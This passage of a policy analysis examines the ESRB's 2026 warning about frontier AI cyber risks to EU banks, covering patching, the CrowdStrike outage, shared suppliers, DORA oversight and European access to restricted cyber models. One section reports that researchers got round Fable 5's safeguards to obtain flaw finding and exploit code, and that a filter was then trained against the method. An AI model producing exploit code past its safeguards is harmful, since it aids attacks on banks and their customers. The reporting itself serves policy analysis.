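The damage seems to have been smaller than people feared. Alspach (2026) reported on 27 October, in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had confirmed exploitation, but that mass exploitation had apparently not followed. The number of successful attacks was still unclear. On the morning of the release, Cloudflare had set up rules to block the attack traffic, which gave its customers time to patch. A bank can use the same kind of protection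 during an "unpatchable" window if someone knows what the attack looks like.

### Advice for a "patch wave"

On 1 May 2026, two months before the ESRB's warning, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their technology. Many technology makers had put off security work for years, and Whitehouse expected AI to bring a "forced correction", Computer Weekly reported.

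According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC advises starting with internet-facing systems, automating updates where possible and expecting to patch more often. Some old technology may have to be retired if nobody can secure it. SQ Magazine (2026) adds that the NCSC recommends installing updates by default and using "hot patching", which fixes a program without restarting it.

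Banks can reasonably install updates by default on staff laptops, where a faulty patch does limited harm. Doing the same on a payment system would be close to the short-test policy in the worked example, under which a bank would expect 1.2 outages a month. The ECB's July letter to banks also covers patching.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) went beyond advice and ordered US federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones. The deadline can be as short as three days, depending on factors such as evidence of exploitation, how easily an attack can be automated and whether the system is exposed to the public. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that CISA linked the order to AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time available for repairs. CISA therefore responded to the same problem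 by ranking flaws more strictly, while the ESRB worries that ranking will break down.

### Whether ranking still works

Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws that become public. Krebs reports that Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti counts about 95,000 new flaws on the CVE list this year, of which CISA has added 217, or about one in 440, to its list of flaws known to be exploited.

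Goettl says about 40% of the year's exploited flaws are in operating systems, browsers and similar software, where continuous patching can close them quickly. Another 44% are in network equipment exposed to the internet and in tools for managing computers remotely. A bank that knows where it has these systems can concentrate on them. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop that AI "is creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles".

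VulnCheck counted 1.4 exploited flaws for every 100 published in the first half of 2026. At that rate, attackers would exploit fewer than two of the flaws covered by the 120 monthly fixes in the worked example. Critical flaws are more attractive to attackers, but even at ten times the rate they would exploit about 17, well below the 50 fixes that the bank can fully test. On these numbers, the bank has enough testing capacity and mainly needs to identify those flaws in time.

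CISA's list is an incomplete guide for that. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines as decoys. It saw attackers use 61 of its 495 exploited flaws against these machines, and only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, also fits poorly with Narang's remark. It reports that organisations have to patch significantly more flaws from CISA's list and that the gap between disclosure and repair is widening.

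Garrity's most reassuring figure is that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws on the CVE list, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Garrity concludes from this and other evidence that the danger has been "overhyped", but adds that it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up. However, the sample consists of flaws that finders reported so that makers could fix them, and an attacker who finds a zero-day with AI has good reason to keep it off the list.

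The low rate of exploitation also dates from a time when writing an exploit took an expert days or weeks, so attackers had to choose which flaws to pursue. If an exploit takes a few dollars and an hour of computing, they can try flaws that were never worth the effort before, including the minor ones that a bank ranks lowest. In September Childs said he had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws.

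## The 2024 CrowdStrike outage and banks' shared suppliers

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the US security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, including those of many large banks. In its note, the ESRB describes the outage as the largest operational incident in history and uses it to warn of the risks when banks have to patch critical systems quickly and often. But the fault came from a supplier's routine update, not from a bank rushing to patch its systems. The outage better illustrates another danger in the note, which the ESRB calls "common exposures". Banks rely on the same suppliers and software, so one failure can reach many of them at once.

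### What failed

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that companies install on their computers to detect break-ins. CrowdStrike regularly sends new instructions on what to look for to the sensor, the part of Falcon that runs on each machine. At 04:09 UTC that Friday, the company released a file called Channel File 291 with instructions for collecting data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

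CrowdStrike checks such files before release with a program called the Content Validator, and the Content Interpreter then reads them on the customer's machine. According to SecurityWeek's summary of CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the crash began with a mismatch between the inputs the validator checked and the inputs the interpreter received. Because of this mismatch, the file passed the check even though it pointed the interpreter to an input that wasn't there. When the interpreter tried to read that input, it read past the end of its data, an error known as an out-of-bounds read. CrowdStrike had no test that would have caught this.

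The sensor runs inside the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. In an ordinary program, an error like this usually closes only that program. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, Linux and macOS machines did not use the file and kept running.

Banks test patches before they install them, but this precaution was little help because the file arrived automatically. The flaw in the interpreter was already on their machines, where it had caused no trouble until the new file triggered it.

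Many computers were working again within hours. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). That was close to normal, since the number online varies by about 1% from week to week.

### What it cost

The ESRB's figure of over $5 billion matches an estimate from the insurance firm Parametrix. Its *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) puts the loss at $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft. Yeni Şafak (2024) reports that the outage hit about a quarter of these companies, which makes the average loss about $44 million per affected company.

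Healthcare companies lost the most, $1.938 billion, followed by banks with $1.149 billion, according to Claims Journal (2024). Together the two sectors bore 57% of the loss but earned 20% of Fortune 500 revenue. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total loss, because many policies had low limits or large deductibles.

These figures are rough. Parametrix published them within a week of the outage, before all the computers were working again, and they leave out European banks and smaller US companies. They give an idea of the scale but do not show what a similar failure would cost the EU.

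The outage hit roughly 75% of the top banks in the Fortune 500, although CrowdStrike had only 15% of the market for security software in 2023, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The ESRB writes that the reach of a failure depends on the supplier's market share. For financial stability, the relevant share is the supplier's share among large banks, which can be far higher than its share of the whole market.

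Gorelick (2024), writing for Bloomberg, lists stopped markets among the outage's effects. The financial system nevertheless recovered. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that, according to the ECB, no cyber incident has so far become systemic in euro area banking. The CrowdStrike outage, the largest operational incident in history, was systematic in the ESRB's terms, meaning that it put pressure on many institutions at once without impairing the system.

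### What an accident can show about attacks

The outage shows how far one supplier's failure can spread, but it is not evidence that an attacker could cause the same failure. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that attackers could not have used this bug to run their own code or gain more control over a machine, and it describes safeguards against tampering with the company's update files. CrowdStrike is judging its own product, though it says that others reviewed the analysis. To repeat the outage on purpose, an attacker would probably have to take over the supplier's release process, which is much harder than finding one bug.

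An attack could also be worse than the accident. CrowdStrike knew what it had sent out and worked with its customers to repair the damage. An attacker would hide the cause, might delete data as well as crash machines, and could choose the worst day, such as one with unusually large payments. The ten days that near-complete recovery took after the outage is therefore an optimistic estimate for an attack.

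Few attacks would hit so many companies as suddenly as the CrowdStrike outage did. Attackers who exploit a flaw in software that many banks use usually have to break into each bank separately, so the first victims can warn the rest. Automating these break-ins with frontier AI models would leave less time for warnings.

The ECB names the 2017 NotPetya attacks among the few real examples of a major cyber crisis. They are a closer precedent for a malicious version of the CrowdStrike outage, because the attackers spread destructive software through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program.

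### How banks come to share a weakness

The ESRB expects common exposures to cause trouble in two ways. First, banks often use the same or very similar technology, so one flaw in a popular product can lead to a cluster of successful attacks. Each bank must patch its own copy, and those that patch late are in the most danger. Second, attackers can break into a supplier, or tamper with an open source component, and reach its users from there. Even a fully patched bank can be attacked this way, because the harmful code comes from a source it trusts.

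Banks' shared suppliers include providers of cloud computing, cybersecurity services and AI models. Many have suppliers of their own, and the danger from companies further down the chain is called "nth-party risk". For example, a bank may buy a payments product from a software company that rents its servers from a cloud firm, which buys security software from another company. The bank has a contract only with the software company, but a failure at any of these companies can stop its payments.

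Free, open source components are harder to track because they are often built into other products. The ESRB also doubts that all their maintainers can fix flaws as fast as AI models find them. The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how widely a single open source component can spread.

Frontier AI models make software components that many banks share more attractive to attackers. The same search for flaws can help them attack hundreds of banks if it targets a shared component, but only one if it targets a bank's own software.

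### A worked example

In this invented example, 20 banks each have a 2% chance of a serious breach in any month. If their risks are independent, the chance that exactly *k* banks suffer a breach in the same month is:

C(20, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(20 − *k*)

C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* banks out of 20. For five banks it is 15,504, and the formula gives a chance of about 0.0037%. Adding the chances for six or more banks brings the total to about 0.004%, or one month in roughly 2,200 years.

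Now all 20 banks use one component, and it has a 2% chance each month of failing in a way that lets attackers into every bank. The chance that five or more banks suffer a breach together is then at least 2%, about 500 times higher. It is "at least" 2% because the banks may have other weaknesses too. The table leaves those out:

| In any month | Independent risks | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
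| Chance of a breach at a given bank | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of breaches | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a breach at one or more banks | 33% | 2% |
| Chance of a breach at five or more banks | 0.004% | 2% |

A supervisor who inspects the banks one at a time would find the same 2% risk at each, whether or not they share a component. The average number of breaches is also the same. With a shared component, however, the breaches happen together, so long quiet periods are followed by a month in which every bank is breached.

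Good defences at the banks reduce this danger but do not remove it. If each bank has only a 10% chance of a breach when the component fails, perhaps because most banks patch in time, the chance of five or more breaches falls to about 0.09%. That is still more than 20 times what it would be if the risks were independent.

### What past incidents say

About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at a third-party provider, according to the ECB's study *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026). In the EU's first annual report on incidents under DORA, third parties caused a third of technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The two figures probably differ because they cover different institutions and count different events.

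EconoTimes also reports two reassuring findings from the ECB study. Attacks and other malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major incidents, and most major incidents had limited impact. But the ECB's breakdown of causes covers only 21 months, from the first quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, which is too short to show much about rare failures. In the invented example, the shared component would have about a 65% chance of going 21 months without failing, even though it could fail at any time.

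The ECB also found that much of the banks' outsourcing goes to a few large providers outside the EU. An incident at one of them could affect large parts of euro area banking.

### The DORA register and its gaps

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial institutions to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Authorities can compare the registers to find suppliers that many institutions share. The ESRB expects this to help but points out two gaps.

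Some institutions are exempt from keeping a register, so the combined registers do not cover the whole financial system. The registers may also miss dependencies further down the supply chain. Suppose ten banks buy payments software from ten different companies, and all ten products contain the same free component. The registers would list ten separate suppliers, so the banks would appear to have little in common. A list of contracts is unlikely to reveal the shared component, because nobody signs a contract with the volunteers who maintain it.

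The ECB suggests mapping supply chains to reveal such common points of failure. This would take much more work than collecting contracts, because the banks' suppliers would have to say what is in their products and keep that information up to date.

### Supervising the suppliers

DORA also lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider how important the supplier is to the financial system, what part it plays in essential financial activities, and whether its customers could switch to another supplier. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

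One of the authorities then takes the lead in overseeing each supplier. It can request information, investigate and inspect the supplier, and issue recommendations. In some circumstances, the supplier can face financial penalties. Banks remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers. According to A&O Shearman, the authorities said after the ESRB's warning that they were talking to the critical suppliers about how the suppliers are adapting to frontier AI.

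It is uncertain how much control this gives the EU over US companies. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the list includes some of the companies' EU subsidiaries, but regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited. Inspectors can visit an EU subsidiary, but the staff who write and release the software may work elsewhere.

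The list does not yet include specialist AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining the scheme, but there is no timetable. Until then, authorities can oversee Microsoft or Google as critical suppliers under DORA, but not companies that mainly develop AI models.

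### Shared AI providers

On 18 November 2026 the ECB published a study of what happens when many financial firms depend on the same AI providers. Weistroffer (2026), in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, draws on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports its main conclusion: reliance on a small group of providers could amplify risks across the financial system, even if firms use AI for different tasks. One bank may use a model to detect fraud and another to score loans, but if both run on the same provider's systems, an outage there stops both. (Similar models may also lead investors to trade alike, which is a separate risk.)

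The study's figures show that AI use is growing quickly:

- About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, some 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. Northern Europe was ahead of the south and east.
- In the US, finance was among the sectors that used AI more than manufacturing did.
- On Anthropic's Claude.ai service, people handed over whole tasks, instead of working through them with the model, in 39% of task-oriented conversations in August 2025, up from 27% that January.

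The surveys use different definitions of AI and different questions, so their results are not directly comparable. The EU figure covers all kinds of companies, and the Claude.ai figure covers the users of one product. Adoption seems to be much higher in finance. In research from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited by Raconteur, 81% of the financial firms surveyed were adopting AI at some level.

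None of these numbers measures concentration. To measure it, authorities would need to know how many banks use each provider, for which services, and how quickly they could replace it. The study calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. A bank can also depend on an AI developer without a contract with it, because the developer's model may be part of another supplier's product. The register might then show only that supplier.

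The consequences also depend on what the AI does. A bank can manage for a week without a model that drafts internal reports, but if it loses one that stops fraudulent payments, it may have to delay payments or let more fraud through. All but one of the leading AI providers that the financial sector uses are headquartered outside the EU, so a foreign government's decision could also cut off access.

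The ECB's Vice-President, Boris Vujčić, has made the same point about technology suppliers in general. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), he wrote that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk. Two days earlier, he had told a conference in Frankfurt that this concentration could have systemic effects, according to trend.at's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026).

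### Whether large providers are safer

Concentration also has benefits. The ECB says large providers may have privileged access to frontier AI models and the expertise to use them to protect themselves and their customers. They can also fix a flaw once for everyone or block an attack for all their customers, as Cloudflare did with the PHP flaws.

A bank that moves its systems from poorly maintained servers of its own to a well-run cloud may well become safer. The ECB's latest annual review of the banks it supervises found cyber and technology weaknesses at 92% of them, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*).

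That does not make the financial system safer to the same degree. Suppose the shared component in the worked example comes from an excellent provider, which cuts the monthly chance of failure from 2% to 0.5%. Each bank is four times safer, and the average number of breaches falls from 0.4 to 0.1 a month. But the chance of five or more breaches at once is now 0.5%, still about 130 times higher than if each bank had an independent 2% risk. To bring that chance down to the level with independent risks, the provider would have to be about 500 times safer than the banks.

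The comparison is somewhat unfair to cloud providers, because banks that run their own systems still buy the same operating systems and security software as each other. Industries that relied on computers on their own premises suffered more in the CrowdStrike outage than those that used the cloud, according to Parametrix findings reported by Yeni Şafak. A bank that left a large cloud provider would remove one shared exposure but keep many others, and it would have fewer specialists to defend it.

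A more practical aim is to ensure that banks can cope when a shared supplier fails. The ECB proposes that banks, suppliers and authorities draw up contingency plans together and test them regularly. It also suggests that the public prepare, for instance by keeping enough cash.

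## Europe's access to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

A bank can use a frontier AI model to find flaws in its own systems only if the developer grants it access. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could use their strongest cyber models, and most of the first users were American. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. The ESRB sees Europe's dependence on this access as a risk to financial stability, because both the companies and the governments that can restrict them are outside the EU.

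### Two restricted programmes

In April, Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. About 50 partners joined at first, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic named. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) adds four other American banks as reported users: Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup.

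OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, followed in May. Its users get different versions of the model depending on how thoroughly OpenAI has vetted them. OpenAI illustrated this with a published flaw in React, a widely used set of web components. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote one but would not try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group could use, wrote one and tried it on a live system. OpenAI recommends the middle version for most defensive work, including finding flaws and checking patches. A bank would need GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to test its own systems by attacking them.

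### Europe's wait from April to June

European officials and banks asked for Mythos almost as soon as Anthropic announced it:

- On 21 April, Bundesbank President Joachim Nagel said that all relevant institutions should have access, to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).
- On 26 April, Cyprus Mail (2026) carried a Reuters report in which unnamed sources expected European banks to get the model within days or weeks. In May, euro area banks still did not have it.
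- By 11 May, OpenAI was opening its cyber model to the EU while Anthropic kept Mythos restricted, as eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026) reports. The Spanish bank BBVA and the German broker Scalable Capital already had GPT-5.5, according to Raconteur.
- On 28 May, European Commission officials were due in San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).
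- On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing.
- On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

ENISA could not use the model yet. The two sides still had to agree on how to secure access on the European side, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that they were negotiating how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model. A cybersecurity agency has good reason to be careful about this, since a model that searches its systems for weaknesses also produces a list of them.

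### What the US government ordered

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

Three days later the US government restricted both. It has not published the order, so the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which received it, and from reporting on the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to have a licence to export or re-export the models or transfer them within the country, with penalties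 if it did not comply.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. This also cut off US citizens, whom the order had not banned from using the models.

The order probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

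The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often.

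On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its own post, Anthropic promised to give US officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards for testing before a broad release.

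The ESRB's account was out of date when it was published. The General Board adopted the warning on 25 June, while the order was in force, but the ESRB published the note a week after the controls ended. The ESRB reports in the note that Anthropic had revoked access to its latest models, but does not mention that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. In a footnote, it also says Project Glasswing had been "effectively halted", which is probably too strong. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, and Glasswing had started with one of those, Mythos Preview.

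### What Europe could use afterwards

After the controls ended, Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government on access for others. By 14 July it had begun to release the model outside the United States. Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that the large British banks still had no date for getting it. Only a very small number of banks in Britain had access to Mythos, mainly the local operations of US lenders.

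ENISA's access became public on 10 September. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency had Mythos 5, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

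This confirmation came 101 days after the first report of the offer to ENISA. The export controls were in force for 18 of those days. The negotiations over terms and Anthropic's slower release to partners outside the US probably explain much of the remaining delay.

As of December 2026, security teams can apply for the cyber capabilities of the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic and OpenAI both vet applicants, so a euro area bank cannot simply buy access. Public confirmations of access cover ENISA and a few companies such as BBVA, but they do not show how many euro area banks have the strongest models.

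Banks may also benefit through their suppliers. In June OpenAI began letting security companies build GPT-5.5, with the reduced refusals it offers vetted defenders, into the services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, the company's code-scanning product, and would soon be part of partners' security tools. A bank that uses such a product gets some of the model's help without joining a restricted programme itself, though it still depends on a US developer.

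### Why the ESRB sees access as a financial risk

Most leading developers are based in the United States, and some, such as DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba, are Chinese. The ESRB names the French company Mistral as the only prominent developer in the EU. It expects governments to increasingly treat models with cyber capabilities as a matter of national security. Governments could then restrict exports of these models, as they once restricted encryption software and now restrict advanced chips.

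The ESRB sees several dangers in this. A foreign government could use access as leverage, for instance by threatening to cut off European banks during a trade dispute. It could also require a developer to withhold the most advanced features from customers abroad, which would give the banks that have them a competitive advantage.

The June order is good evidence that access can disappear suddenly, but weak evidence of pressure on Europe. The government was responding to a reported security problem, and the suspension also affected American customers. European banks also lost little they could have used for defence. Fable 5 had been out for three days and passed cybersecurity questions to a less capable model, while Mythos 5 had reached only a few partners.

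Events in the weeks after the order better support the ESRB's warning. Although the controls had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved, although the administration had only asked it to. European access can therefore depend on US officials even when no export rule is in force. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Those interests may often match Europe's, but European authorities have no say in how the US government defines them.

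### Unequal access within the EU

The ESRB is also concerned that unequal access would fragment the EU's single market. A bank licensed in one member state can do business in the others, so banks compete across borders. If only banks in some countries could test their systems with the best models, customers might move their money to those better protected banks. The less protected banks would still be connected to the rest through payments and loans, so an attack on them could spread.

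In the note, the ESRB points out that the restricted programmes had reached EU institutions but not all member states. OpenAI's June list of partnerships included the EU institutions, France, Germany and Poland. A government's partnership does not reliably indicate what its banks can use. Spain was not on the list, but the Spanish bank BBVA had access to GPT-5.5 in May.

The size of a bank may matter as much as its location. The ESRB points out that some defence costs, such as software licences and specialist staff, are fixed. Suppose a team that can work with a frontier model costs €3 million a year. That is 0.1% of annual costs for a bank that spends €3 billion a year, but 5% for one that spends €60 million. Allowing both banks to use the model would not remove this difference. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry initiatives to frontier models so that institutions can respond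 together. Small banks could, for example, share a testing team.

### Confidence and funding costs

Finally, the ESRB argues that if investors come to believe the EU cannot defend its financial system, they may demand higher interest to lend to its banks, and some business may move elsewhere. For a bank that borrows €50 billion on the markets, an extra 0.1 percentage points would cost €50 million a year once it had renewed all its debt at the higher rate, even if it never suffered an attack.

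The mechanism is plausible, but the ESRB offers no estimate of its size and no evidence that it has begun. It would require investors to think European banks are less safe than others specifically because of their access to AI. Bank funding costs also depend on interest rates, capital and the economy, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

### What the ESRB wants

The ESRB calls for timely and proportionate access to frontier models for the Union and its member states. Access needs to be timely because models quickly become outdated, as ENISA's experience with Mythos 5 and 5.1 illustrates. Proportionate access can include restrictions. For example, a bank that wants to check its own code does not need a model that will attack a live system on request.

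In the press release quoted in PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026), the ESRB also calls on the EU to expand its "capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy". In practice, this means having people who can use and evaluate such models, and being able to manage if a foreign supplier withdraws.

BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank by assets, is one of several European institutions helping Mistral develop a cyber model as a counterpart to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. A foreign government would find it much harder to cut off access to a French model, though Mistral may still rely on foreign chips. But the model would give European banks weaker protection if it missed many of the flaws that attackers can find with better models.

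European banks could also use models with published weights. A bank that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines can keep using it even if the developer or the Chinese government objects. Kimi K3 was weaker than Mythos Preview in the UK institute's test, and a European bank might hesitate to let a Chinese model search its systems, but the bank could keep such a model as a fallback. The ESRB does not discuss this option in the note.

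Other officials prefer cooperation to separate national capacity. In July, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey again urged the United States to work with other countries on the risks from frontier AI, because the systems involved cross borders. Cooperation would be cheaper than building a rival to Mythos, but it would not protect European banks if the United States later stopped cooperating.

### Wider access and the risk of leaks

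Every organisation with access is another place where an attacker could steal a login or bribe an employee. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use the model, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is:

1 − 0.999^*n*

That is about 5% a year for the first 50 Glasswing partners, 18% for 200 (roughly the number after the June expansion) and 86% for 2,000. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. At that scale, a developer has to assume that some access will leak.

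The small April rollout already raised doubts. Mythos might be less secure than advertised, according to FStech's *European banks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos ‘soon’*, which cited a Bloomberg report. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to restrict it for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

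Adding banks as customers mainly increases the risk of stolen logins, not of a stolen model, as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. A developer can cancel a stolen login and look for signs of misuse, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the model. Since 1 June, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive models to have extra account security.

The case for denying European banks access weakens as similar models spread. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Once attackers can get such a model elsewhere, excluding a European bank does little to stop them and still denies the bank the tool.

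### How much access helped

In May, large US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged, according to a Reuters report cited in Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*. These banks are among the best funded in the world, so a typical European bank probably has as many weaknesses left to fix.

The report does not show how much safer the banks became. That depends on how serious the weaknesses were, whether attackers could have reached them, and whether a publicly available model would also have found them. Comparing breaches at banks with and without Mythos would provide better evidence, but serious breaches are rare, so collecting enough data would take years.

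Finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them, and Anthropic says fixing them is now the slow part. Many Glasswing partners also use the model to write patches.

European banks also benefited from other organisations' access. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw that Mythos found, every bank that installs the patch is safer. Many of the partners that joined in June maintain software used around the world. Banks without access are worse off mainly because no outside partner will check the software they wrote themselves or the way they have connected their systems.

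Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, said in May that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" and that it made action even more critical. He had a good case. Anthropic's review of the Amazon report suggests that widely available models can find at least some of the same flaws, and GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview in the British test. A bank can also limit how far an intruder gets without knowing which flaw the intruder will use. One expert told CyberScoop that such limits affect the damage from a breach more than the speed of finding the flaw does.

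Access still matters even if his argument is right. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for Firefox flaws far more often than its predecessor, so weaker models are a poor substitute when a bank needs to know which of its flaws an attacker could exploit. Knowing this would help the bank decide what to patch first.

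## The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 and the balance between attackers and defenders

The ESRB wrote in July that attackers would benefit from frontier AI models before banks did. The first chance to check this came in autumn 2026, when British and American cybersecurity agencies reported attacks by people using AI agents. The European Commission was one of the victims. The attackers mostly used weaknesses that organisations could have fixed long before. By mid-November, no cyber incident had become systemic in euro area banking.

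### Why the ESRB expected attackers to gain first

The ESRB writes in the note that frontier models lower the barrier to entry for attackers, so banks have to take many more groups seriously. The ESRB believes that earlier advances in AI helped defenders more than attackers, so this would reverse the usual pattern.

An invented example shows how much a lower price can matter. A gang pays specialists €20,000 to attack one firm, and 2% of such attacks succeed. To break even, the gang must make €1 million from each success (€20,000 ÷ 0.02). An AI agent costs only €200 per firm, but just 0.5% of its attacks succeed. The gang now breaks even at €40,000 per success (€200 ÷ 0.005). For €20,000, it can attack 100 firms and expect 0.5 successes instead of 0.02. The example leaves out the cost of laundering the money and the risk of arrest, which AI may reduce much less.

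Defenders can use the same models, but uptime and testing rules, slow suppliers, overstretched open source projects and old systems hold them back. Attackers have none of these constraints. A bank has to be much more careful than a gang about what it lets an AI agent do, because the bank suffers the damage if either one's agent crashes its payment server by mistake.

Defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, according to the UK NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defence systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

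The ECB reaches a similar conclusion in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the ECB's economists point out that AI agents make attacks cheap, while defenders must pay for the most advanced models and follow rules on their use, and regulation slows their decisions. The three institutions agree about the near term, though their shared view is mostly a judgement about how organisations work.

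Slow suppliers have since drawn criticism themselves. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies and to develop "quick and dirty" answers.

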